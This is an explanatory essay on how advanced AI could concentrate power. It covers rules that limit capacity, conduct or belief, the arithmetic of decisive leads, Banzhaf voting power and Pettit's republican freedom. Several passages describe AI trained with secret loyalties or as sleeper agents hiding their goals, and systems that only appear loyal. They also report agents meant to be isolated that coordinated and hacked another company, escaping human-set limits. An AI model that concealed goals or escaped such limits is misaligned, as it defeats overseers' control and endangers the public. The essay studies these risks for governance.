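# Preventing AI-enabled concentration of power without enforcing ideological uniformity

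## How AI could concentrate power, and why pluralism is at stake

Advanced AI could let one person, company, state or AI system gain power that nobody else can check. AI governance researchers treat this concentration of power as a risk in its own right, because it could happen even if every AI system worked exactly as its operators intended.

A few companies already dominate parts of the AI industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to 2025 figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. In November 2026 the United Nations' human rights chief warned that AI was being governed in an almost mediaeval way, with a few tech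 barons holding the power, according to Digital Journal's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026).

A society that wants to stop AI from concentrating power further needs rules and someone strong enough to enforce them. It is an open question whether such rules must also narrow the range of beliefs and ways of life the society permits.

### Basic terms

Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the extent to which an actor can bring about the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. If a ministry can flood a valley for a reservoir despite the objections of farmers there, it has power over them in that matter.

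Power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can settle important matters over everyone else's resistance. A junta that sets the budget, picks the judges and decides what the newspapers print has concentrated power within one country. Much of this problem predates AI. In *Extreme power concentration*, a survey for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar counts almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. Yet she also finds that power is still fairly spread out globally. For instance, no company earns as much as 1% of global output.

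A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could overpower all others even if they joined forces. A state that could disable all its rivals' weapons at once by cyberattack would have one. The junta lacks such an advantage because its neighbours could still invade.

Pluralism is the lasting coexistence of people and groups with different beliefs, aims and ways of life, each able to act on them. For example, a city is pluralist if a monastery and a secular commune can both own land, run schools and petition the council. A state that closes its citizens' schools and meetings is not pluralist, even if it lets them believe what they like.

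Ideological uniformity means that every person or machine that holds power must share one set of beliefs or values. The familiar case is a one-party state that admits only professed believers to office, but machines may come to hold power too. If a government staffed its ministries with copies of one AI model, all with the same political outlook from training, its administration would be uniform even if its citizens still disagreed.

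Most of the writing on AI and power concentration concerns an extreme form, which Stead and Hobbs define by three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition excludes a company that grows enormously rich from AI while elections and courts keep working, because it meets only the first condition. It also excludes a dictator who uses AI to watch the population but whom the army could still remove, because nothing has been entrenched. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is more sceptical, similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

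### Why rulers have needed other people

Ruling takes a lot of people, and the usual means of correction have depended on this more than constitutions reflect. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to carry weapons, civil servants to process orders, and workers to produce the country's wealth.

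*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more responsive to their people because they needed taxes, labour and recruits from them. A government that wants a motivated army and an educated workforce has reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, because individuals can refuse orders, and whole forces may overthrow the government or stand by while someone else does.

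Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources. Such governments tax their citizens little, hear less from them, and can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. These states are useful evidence that the bargain between a government and its citizens weakens when the government depends on them less, even without AI. But the evidence is limited, because rentier states still employ human soldiers and no state has ever been able to do without people entirely.

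A coup can take surprisingly few people. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. According to 80,000 Hours, drawing on a scholar of coups named Singh, a coup is a coordination game that the plotters win if they can keep other units from acting together against them. So even the coup in Ghana depended on many other people standing aside. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, and coups almost never happen.

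AI labour could let a few people carry out large projects without the cooperation of many others, because an operator can copy it, run it around the clock and train it to obey. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Organisations on this scale have relied on people who can ask questions, quit or talk to a journalist. Forethought estimates that if AI systems matched the efficiency of the human brain, an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Whoever directed such a workforce would not have to persuade it. Strikes would also lose their force, since they work by withholding labour that someone needs.

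Automation has gone furthest inside the AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic indicating that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and that by August they were doing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. These figures cover work inside an AI company, whereas the argument about rulers also requires automating the work of soldiers and officials.

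### Routes to concentrated power

The most direct way to concentrate power with AI is to use systems that obey one person to seize an institution. An April 2025 report from Forethought identifies three risk factors, all of which would require AI well beyond what existed at the time.

AI could concentrate power through an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning one trained to follow a particular leader's instructions. This could happen openly. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

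Another is secret loyalty, where someone has trained an AI system to covertly serve a particular person or group. A chief executive who has replaced human engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build this loyalty into the next model. That model would pass it on to its successor, and so on, until a later model ran military drones after passing every test the army gave it. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. The deception in present systems has been judged basic and easy to discover, and detection is expected to improve. But auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data.

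The remaining factor is exclusive access. Companies use new models internally for months before release, and the public may never get the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons design. People could keep each other in check if everyone had these tools, but if only a few executives or officials have them, the rest may not even know how strong the tools are. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties easier to insert and harder for outsiders to find, which is a reason to treat the factors as one problem. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only as long as none of them far surpasses the rest in making and carrying out plans, and that a modest lead could become a decisive one.

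AI owners could also become rich enough to bypass institutions without breaking the law. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and 80,000 Hours considers what happens if much of that money goes to the owners of AI instead. Governments would then draw most of their revenue from a few companies and lose their self-interested reason to keep voters healthy and productive, though elections might continue. In the extreme case, one company or country would grow richer than the rest of the world combined, and existing governments would be unable to enforce their laws against it. Hadshar calls this speculative, partly because the leader would have to forgo gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman warns of a milder version, in which the power of the largest data-centre companies could revive the tainted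 democracy of the Gilded Age, the period of great industrial fortunes in the late nineteenth-century United States.

People can resist either of these only if they notice it. 80,000 Hours uses the term "epistemic interference" for the erosion of the public's ability to understand events and coordinate a response. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy about what AI can do, or a persuasion campaign tailored to each member of a legislature. Some might be unintended. Citizens who rely on AI advisers may get advice that slightly favours the company that built the AI, because no one thought carefully about the training. Hadshar regards this as the least studied route to concentrated power and doubts that it would be enough without the others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes how it might look to people living through it. Elections go on, people grow richer and vote for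 whoever offers the best material rewards, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes people's ideological commitments without banning any beliefs.

People could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or boycotting, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Wages are the clearest example of this dependence. Labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and firms make what workers want because workers spend their pay. If AI does the work, workers will no longer be paid, and firms will eventually have no reason to make those things.

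Each step towards that point could be sensible for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps human officials fears falling behind its rivals. Fixing one problem can also create another. If the state supports its citizens out of AI revenue, for example, they depend on a state that no longer needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* is an argument from incentives and historical analogies rather than a finding, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes its mechanisms. No society has ever run without human labour, so the claim is hard to confirm or dismiss.

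The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most, and power might well stay distributed. AI progress could level off, competition could keep many companies near the front, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve existing checks. Numerical estimates are largely guesswork. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, for example, the online writer nonplus (2026) gives a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend.

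### When the AI system is the actor

All of these routes could end with an AI system in charge instead of a person. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might seek power for itself. Forethought notes that a coup leader could take power with the help of systems that only appear loyal, then later lose it to them. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if no system seeks power, as long as people keep handing decisions over to AI. 80,000 Hours sees no clear line between power concentrating in human hands and in AI systems, and expects many scenarios to involve some of both.

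*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and treats AI as already a centre of power, alongside the state, enterprises and the people. In its account, AI's main influence for now is over what counts as fact and how people interpret it. Some evidence suggests that AI systems can act together against their operators' wishes. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to complete a security test in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The agents escaped limits that humans had set, though they were not trying to gain political power.

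### What happens to pluralism, and three kinds of safeguard

When fewer people make decisions, fewer values shape the future, whoever those people are. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make their moral blind spots permanent policy. Past rulers' creeds often weakened after they died, but AI systems could keep applying a ruler's values indefinitely. Stead and Hobbs call this values lock-in and list it among the ways power becomes entrenched.

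One counterargument is that a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor and imprison people, since autocrats do so partly to protect their position. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility but doesn't find it very convincing, because spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. Even a mild ruler would offer less than pluralism, because pluralism has to last, and the ruler could withdraw the permission to differ at any time without anyone being able to object effectively.

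So pluralism gives people a reason to want safeguards. Safeguards differ, however, in what they act on.

A capacity rule limits how much power an actor may hold, whatever the actor believes. For example, Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

A conduct rule forbids certain acts, such as assisting a coup, whatever the motive. An AI system that refuses to help with any coup follows such a rule. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of how much models help users who seek to shift power, reports that Anthropic's policies already prohibit help with illegitimate concentration of power.

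A belief rule favours or excludes people, groups or AI systems because of the views they hold or express. For example, a legislature that feared a coup might bar all supporters of an authoritarian party from running AI companies, including those who had never plotted anything.

A rule is a belief rule if it treats actors with the same resources and actions differently because of their opinions. The bar on party supporters does this, since it can treat two executives differently when only their politics differ. The limit on military AI applies equally to a pacifist general and a fascist one, and the ban on assisting coups applies whatever the coup's cause. Only a belief rule directly requires uniformity, because complying with it requires holding, or at least professing, an acceptable view.

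Capacity and conduct rules may still reduce pluralism as a side effect. A tight limit on who may run large computing clusters could leave a religious community or a small nation unable to train its own model, and dependent on models that reflect someone else's outlook. A ban on helping illegitimate seizures of power requires someone to decide which seizures are illegitimate. Forethought raises the case of a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. Whatever answer developers have trained into their systems will then favour one side, and if every system has the same answer, the other side will get no help from any of them.

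Unchecked power is dangerous because its holder could impose one creed on everyone, but any institution strong enough to prevent unchecked power could do the same. 80,000 Hours concedes that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Voters can restrain a government by removing it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes, but officeholders can also restrain voters, for instance by restricting their speech, and AI may give officeholders the better tools. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that even a state trying to protect its citizens from harmful AI-made culture may become the judge of acceptable expression.

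Leaving everyone alone is also risky, because it is unclear whether anyone can monitor dangerous uses of powerful AI when access is wide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe. A regulator that can inspect every data centre and shut down any model could stop a company from building a private army, but it could also shut down models whose answers its officials dislike.

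## When a lead in AI becomes decisive

Whoever writes a capacity rule has to decide how much power is too much. A company can have the best AI for years and still be unable to overpower its rivals or the state. Simple arithmetic shows when a lead would become decisive.

### The same lead at different speeds

Suppose the capability of AI systems doubles every T months and one developer is L months ahead of the others. The others need L months to match the leader's current systems, and capability doubles L/T times in that period. So the leader's systems are 2^(L/T) times as capable as theirs.

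The table shows this calculation for a three-month lead. The last column gives the leader's share of the total capability of all five competitors, assuming the other four are equal to one another.

| Doubling time (T) | Leader's capability compared with one rival | Leader's share against four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 23% |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 26% |
| 3 months | 2 times | 33% |
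| 1 month | 8 times | 67% |

A three-month lead puts a developer barely ahead if AI capability doubles every year, but makes it twice as capable as four equally capable rivals combined if capability doubles every month. That advantage would be decisive if the rivals' combined capability were simply the sum of their individual capabilities and nothing else mattered. Under the same assumptions, a leader surpasses four such rivals combined once it is more than two doublings ahead, however many months that takes.

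In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and she considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will matter much more. If a company has such a lead around the time AI matches people at AI research, Cotra sees a good chance that it would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The police and the army might then have no defense against that company's AI other than the AI itself.

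The doubling time already seems to be shrinking. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But index points don't measure multiples of capability, so they don't fit the formula. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, fits it better. In offensive cybersecurity, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, that length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. GLM-5, an open-weight model, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months as well, so L/T was 1 and the leaders could complete tasks twice as long as GLM-5 could.

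A doubling time of one month would be a far bigger change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. This is a forecast, and the cybersecurity figures fall far short of it.

The formula also holds only if everyone improves at the same pace. A leader that keeps its best AI for its own research could shorten its doubling time without shortening anyone else's. If two companies start out equally capable, but one doubles its capability every three months and the other every six, the faster one will be four times as capable after a year and 16 times as capable after two. This is one reason Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, as well as to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

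### Increasing returns

Fast growth doesn't increase a leader's share if its rivals grow at the same rate. Suppose one company has 200,000 chips, another has 100,000, and both grow their stock by 50% each year. After a year they have 300,000 and 150,000. The gap keeps widening, but the larger company's share of their combined chips stays at two-thirds.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the example of an actor that makes more than twice the progress with twice the resources. Suppose each company's yearly gain in resources is a tenth of the square of its current resources. A company with 2 units of resources then gains 0.4 in the first year, while one with 1 unit gains 0.1. The larger company's share of their combined resources rises from 67% to 82% after five years and 98% after eight.

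If a company with resources R gains kR^p a year, where k and p are constants, it grows at a rate of kR^(p−1). When p is 1, all companies grow at the same rate and their shares stay fixed. When p is below 1, smaller companies grow faster and catch up. When p is above 1, the largest company grows fastest and its share approaches 100%. This would eventually happen even if p were 1.01, but so slowly that something else would probably intervene first.

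AI companies could plausibly have a p above 1, because better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips, and both chips and models speed up research on the next model. But leads have become shorter, which suggests that this effect is not yet strong. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. According to Epoch AI's list of record-holders, the record changed hands five times among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2025 and June 2026. The list includes only released models, so it would not show increasing returns that had begun inside a company.

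### Votes that can never matter

Power can also jump when a share crosses a threshold. The lawyer John Banzhaf developed a measure of power for weighted voting, where some members have more votes than others. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's votes. The member's Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all members.

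Suppose three developers hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the world's AI capability, and any group with more than half can get its way. No developer can do this alone, but any two can together. Each is critical to two winning coalitions, so each has a power index of one-third, and the developer with 20% has as much power as the one with 45%.

If the shares shift to 55%, 25% and 20%, the first developer can win alone and nobody can win without it. Its index rises to 1 and the others' fall to 0, although its share has grown by only ten points. A higher threshold would give the others some power back. If winning took two-thirds, the first developer would need a partner and its index would be three-fifths. This matters to anyone who sets voting shares in an international AI project.

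Banzhaf's example in *Weighted voting doesn't work* (1965) was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, whose voting system he argued was unfair. In 1964 the board's six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a motion, but one of them with all three smaller members had at most 56 votes. The member for North Hempstead, who had 21 votes (18%), could therefore never affect a result.

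Luxembourg had the same problem in the early European Community, as *Voting power* explains. It had one vote, every other member had an even number, and a decision needed 12, so Luxembourg's vote could never make the difference. If another country with one vote had joined, the two together could have supplied the last two votes, and Luxembourg would have gained power without gaining votes. A small additional actor can affect the balance among AI developers in the same way.

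The index treats every coalition as equally likely, though real members have allies and enemies. According to *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), the US Supreme Court in 1989 called the index an unrealistic way to determine whether citizens have an equal voice. Nassau County was using Banzhaf's method to allocate votes by the time of *Jackson*, and the plaintiffs objected that the votes were not proportional to population. The index is more useful for finding members who have no power, since a member who is critical to no coalition stays powerless whichever coalitions form.

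### What the arithmetic leaves out

A developer that is eight times as capable may not be able to do eight times as much, because experiments take time and factories and power stations take even longer to build. These bottlenecks slow the leader and give others time to catch up.

Followers can also progress by reading published research, hiring the leader's staff and training their models on the leader's outputs, all of which is cheaper than making the discoveries again. Stealing a model's weights is faster, because the thief has the same model that day. Theft can create a lead as well as end one, and Stead and Hobbs list hacking among the ways one actor could gain an advantage instantly.

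Whether a lead is decisive also depends on how easy it is to attack compared with defending. A country that can hide its weapons and disconnect its power grid might hold out against a far more capable opponent. In software, however, attackers can do a lot with second-best AI. Research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An actor that is behind could use such a tool to hurt a leader attempting a takeover, but it could also harm everyone else.

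Banzhaf's method counts any coalition with enough votes to win, but the leader's rivals still have to form one. They may distrust one another, or each may wait for someone else to take the risk. The leader could also buy one of them off. Cotra adds that misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments, in which case two militaries that seem to balance each other would not act as a check.

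### How large the gaps are now

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 points on Epoch AI's index at the end of November 2026. Other developers are not far behind. In September the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, followed by SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and Google.

The leading companies have more powerful models than the ones they have released, though. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. OpenAI has published a chart of how well its models predict text, on which lower scores are better. Parekh reads the scores as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for its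 successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.73 for an unreleased model. If that reading is right, the gap between OpenAI's best public model and its unreleased one is larger than the gap between its last two public models.

Anyone with enough hardware can run open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models shows how far behind everyone else is. For each leading open model on 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a closed model first reached the same score. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

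Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. They were eight points behind on a capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model when it came out in June, was similar overall to a closed model from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate, because open models do worse on private tests.

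It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But in October Epoch AI put the newer open model GLM-5.3 at 6–7 months behind. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete still doubles every 5.7 months, the best closed models can complete tasks a little over twice as long as the best open one can. That is a real advantage, but far too small to overpower everyone else combined.

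### Who controls the chips

Computing power is easier to measure than capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. By its middle estimates, OpenAI used 28% of the five companies' total, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta's AI lab 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. These estimates are rough, but Google DeepMind's share would be only 44% even if its use were at the top of its estimated range and the others' at the bottom of theirs.

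If these shares were votes under majority rule, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have a Banzhaf index of two-sevenths, and the other three would have one-seventh each. SpaceXAI would have the same voting power as Anthropic despite having about half as much computing power. Nobody votes this way, but the exercise shows that no developer has more computing power than the other four combined. Epoch AI also estimates that all five together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using only 10–15%.

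Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of the computing power that manufacturers have sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use, sometimes from competitors. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

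The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A supplier that every developer needs can block any of them, and whoever controlled it could cut off all of a leader's rivals at once. Five developers may therefore provide fewer than five independent checks.

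### Why market share is a poor alarm

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for a large share of business use of AI, but that share measures sales, and a company can gain power while its sales fall. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. A company that did so could lose customers to rivals while its lead in capability grew.

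Market share can also draw attention to the wrong company. If the developers with 35% and 20% in the earlier example merged, they would hold 55% and all the power, leaving none for the developer with 45%, which had looked the most dangerous.

A better warning sign is a fall in the number of independent actors that can block the leader. Such an actor needs chips and models that the leader cannot cut off, and enough capability, alone or with realistic allies, to stop the leader from getting its way. Regulators could count these actors without asking what they believe, though they would still have to judge whether each one would ever oppose the leader.

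## Freedom as non-domination, and how much agreement it needs

A developer that nobody could block might still never harm anyone. Its owners could be decent people, and its AI systems could leave everyone to live as they liked. Philosophers disagree about what freedom is, and so about whether people under such a company would be free. Some think it is enough that the powerful behave well, while others think people are free only if the powerful couldn't get away with behaving badly.

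### A kind master is still a master

The more familiar view, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous, is that people are free as long as others don't interfere with their choices. Berlin compared the options in a choice to doors. For a person to be free, all of the doors have to be open, including the ones they don't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

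Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, replies that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them at will, because anyone who walks through does so only with the doorkeeper's permission. For Pettit, a person is unfree in a choice if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with it, whether or not they use that power. He calls this domination and takes the idea from the Roman republicans, who held that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave. His modern examples include a wife whose husband has legal powers that she lacks, and a worker whose employer can fire her for any reason. Both women are dominated even if the husband and the employer are kind and wish they didn't have the power.

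The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* supports Pettit with two cases against defining freedom as non-interference. In the first, a slave learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference every year. By that definition he is becoming freer, though he is as much a slave as before. In the second, a colony that its empire mostly ignored wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. The definition implies that the colonists became less free when they began to govern themselves.

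### What counts as control

Power does not dominate people if they control it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she begs for it without giving notice and he refuses, he interferes with her, but on terms she set. If he had taken the key himself because he thought she drank too much, he would dominate her, however good his reasons were.

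Citizens can control a state in a similar way. A state that taxes people and punishes crimes interferes with them, but on Pettit's account it does not dominate them if they share equally in directing it. They do this partly through elections and partly through contestation, which means challenging particular decisions. Contestation requires officials to give public reasons for what they do, everyone to have an equal chance to object, and an impartial body such as a court to hear the objections. If a government ignored all of these controls, its citizens would have to be ready to resist it.

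No law can make interference impossible, so Pettit needs a standard for how much protection is enough. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Since the test depends on whether there is good reason for fear, a timid man who is afraid of a harmless neighbour passes it, while a slave who fears nobody fails. The test also allows some inequality. One citizen can own a yacht while another takes the bus, as long as neither has to flatter the other.

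### A benevolent company with a decisive advantage

Suppose a company had AI that could defeat all the world's armies combined, but used it only to make cheap medicine and let every school teach what it liked. If freedom means not being interfered with, nobody would have lost any freedom. On Pettit's account, people would have lost freedom, because every school would be teaching by the company's permission. A headteacher who wanted to tell her pupils that someone should break up the company would have reason to hesitate, even if it had never punished a critic.

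It is hard to see how anyone with a decisive advantage could avoid dominating people, because nobody could force them to keep their promises. If a company had such an advantage, a charter guaranteeing free elections would bind it only for as long as it chose to honour the charter. The same would be true of any promise made by a superintelligent AI system, even one that wanted the best for everyone.

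A possible exception is an AI system that is unable to abuse its power. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points out that Pettit accepts an inner restraint as protection if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A man too afraid of knives to touch one won't stab anyone, even if he stops believing that stabbing is wrong. A trained refusal to attack a legislature might work like the phobia, but researchers would have to show that it does. Anyone able to retrain the system would also still have the power to interfere with others.

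### Simpson's objection

Simpson mainly argues that if the mere capacity to interfere makes others unfree, nobody can be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can do so alone. At first, one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave depends on both of them, because either could change her mind and join in, so both dominate him. If all three are kind, two masters would have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still has reason to flatter them, and only their goodwill restrains them. Simpson concludes that they dominate him together.

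The three developers with 45%, 35% and 20% of the world's AI capability are in the same position as these masters. They may regard this as a healthy balance, but everyone else has to hope that no two of them combine.

Pettit could reply that only a single person or organisation can dominate anyone. Simpson thinks that Pettit's own theory rules this out, for the following reasons:

1. A state strong enough to protect people from one another is strong enough to dominate them.
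2. The people must therefore be able to control the state, in the last resort by resisting it.
3. No citizen can do this alone, so the people must have this power as a group, even before they organise.
4. If the people can have power as a group before they organise, so can other groups, such as your neighbours.
5. There is always some group that could overpower you if its members worked together, and only their goodwill stops them.
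6. Goodwill is not control, so that group dominates you.

If the third step is false, the state dominates everyone, and if it is true, other people dominate everyone. Simpson defends the third step with the example of holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and could save him by forming a human chain. If someone shouts "Can we save him?", the right answer is yes, although nobody has linked arms yet.

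He also gives the more realistic case of a Dalit, someone from the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched people for this. The Dalit carries a knife and could fight off one attacker but not several. If all the villagers came to reject the caste system, he would be safe, but only because they had changed their minds.

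Simpson concludes that people can be free even when others have the power to interfere with them, as long as those others restrain themselves. Freedom therefore depends on civic virtue, by which he means at least enough sympathy or moral commitment to keep people from ganging up on others. If he is right, capacity rules can't protect freedom unless people also share some morality.

### Which groups can actually combine

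In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject the fourth step. They argue that a group has the power to act together only if its members, besides being strong enough, know that they share the aim and have a plan that all of them can see. Without that knowledge and a plan, they could not act together even if every one of them wanted to.

Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past neighbours any two of whom could overpower her. If she has 1,000 neighbours, then by Simpson's reasoning she is dominated by each of the 499,500 possible pairs. But two would-be attackers who have never met don't know about each other, and asking around for an accomplice would be risky because most people would be horrified. So the pairs could become dangerous, but they have no power over her yet.

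Some groups meet the conditions. Lovett and Pettit describe an African-American who walks into a café full of white customers in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one customer orders the newcomer out, the others will help enforce the order. The customers therefore dominate the newcomer even when nobody says anything.

This would allow the people to control their government without dominating one another. In a healthy democracy, people who protest against an unconstitutional government can expect others to support them, and civic groups know how to organise resistance. People would probably condemn anyone who tried to rally the same crowd against a random neighbour.

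The reply refutes the claim that every possible group dominates everyone, but it is less convincing for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters could easily make a plan, and that the slave might have good reason to fear them. Yet they deny that the masters dominate him until there is a plan or an obvious way of making one. This is awkward for a theory whose appeal is that free people don't have to flatter anyone.

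Random neighbours are also an easy case, because a crowd that would never turn on one of them might readily turn on a sect that most people despise. The sect's members are safe only if potential attackers expect others to condemn an attack, which depends on what most people believe. Lovett and Pettit could answer that other people's condemnation is an external check on any particular attacker. But this doesn't protect the sect if the attackers are the majority, so some of Simpson's civic virtue seems necessary after all. Simpson wrote a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

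AI could make the reply even weaker, because the reply relies on coordination being difficult. Strangers in a park can't easily find each other, but AI agents can exchange messages in seconds. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face coordinated even though they were supposedly isolated. A few AI companies whose executives know one another are also more like the three masters than like the strangers. Dividing AI capability among these companies protects everyone else only if it remains hard for them to combine.

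### Counting probabilities instead

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how probable interference is. Simpson describes Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that this makes them less free. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (2018), Carter and Shnayderman criticise a theory close to Pettit's. They argue that if the mere possibility of constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen thinks republican freedom might be possible, but its demand for protection is too vague to be sure.

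Lovett and Pettit also care about probability, but they focus on how likely people's protection is to work if someone powerful turns against them, however unlikely that is to happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a company will want to silence its critics, and the law would stop it nine times out of ten. The critics then face a 0.1% risk each year of being silenced. The risk would be the same if there were no such law but the company had a gentler chief executive who was only a tenth as likely to want to silence anyone. Carter and Kramer would have no reason to prefer either arrangement, whereas for Lovett and Pettit only the law protects the critics' freedom.

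If freedom depends only on the overall probability of interference, giving an AI system good values can protect freedom as effectively as limiting the system's power. But the opinions of powerful people then matter a great deal too, which is a reason to adopt belief rules. If people with a certain ideology were more likely to interfere with others, barring them from running AI companies would, on this view, make everyone else freer. Pettit's account offers much less support for such a bar, because a chief executive with approved opinions could still dominate people. It favours capacity rules and enforceable conduct rules.

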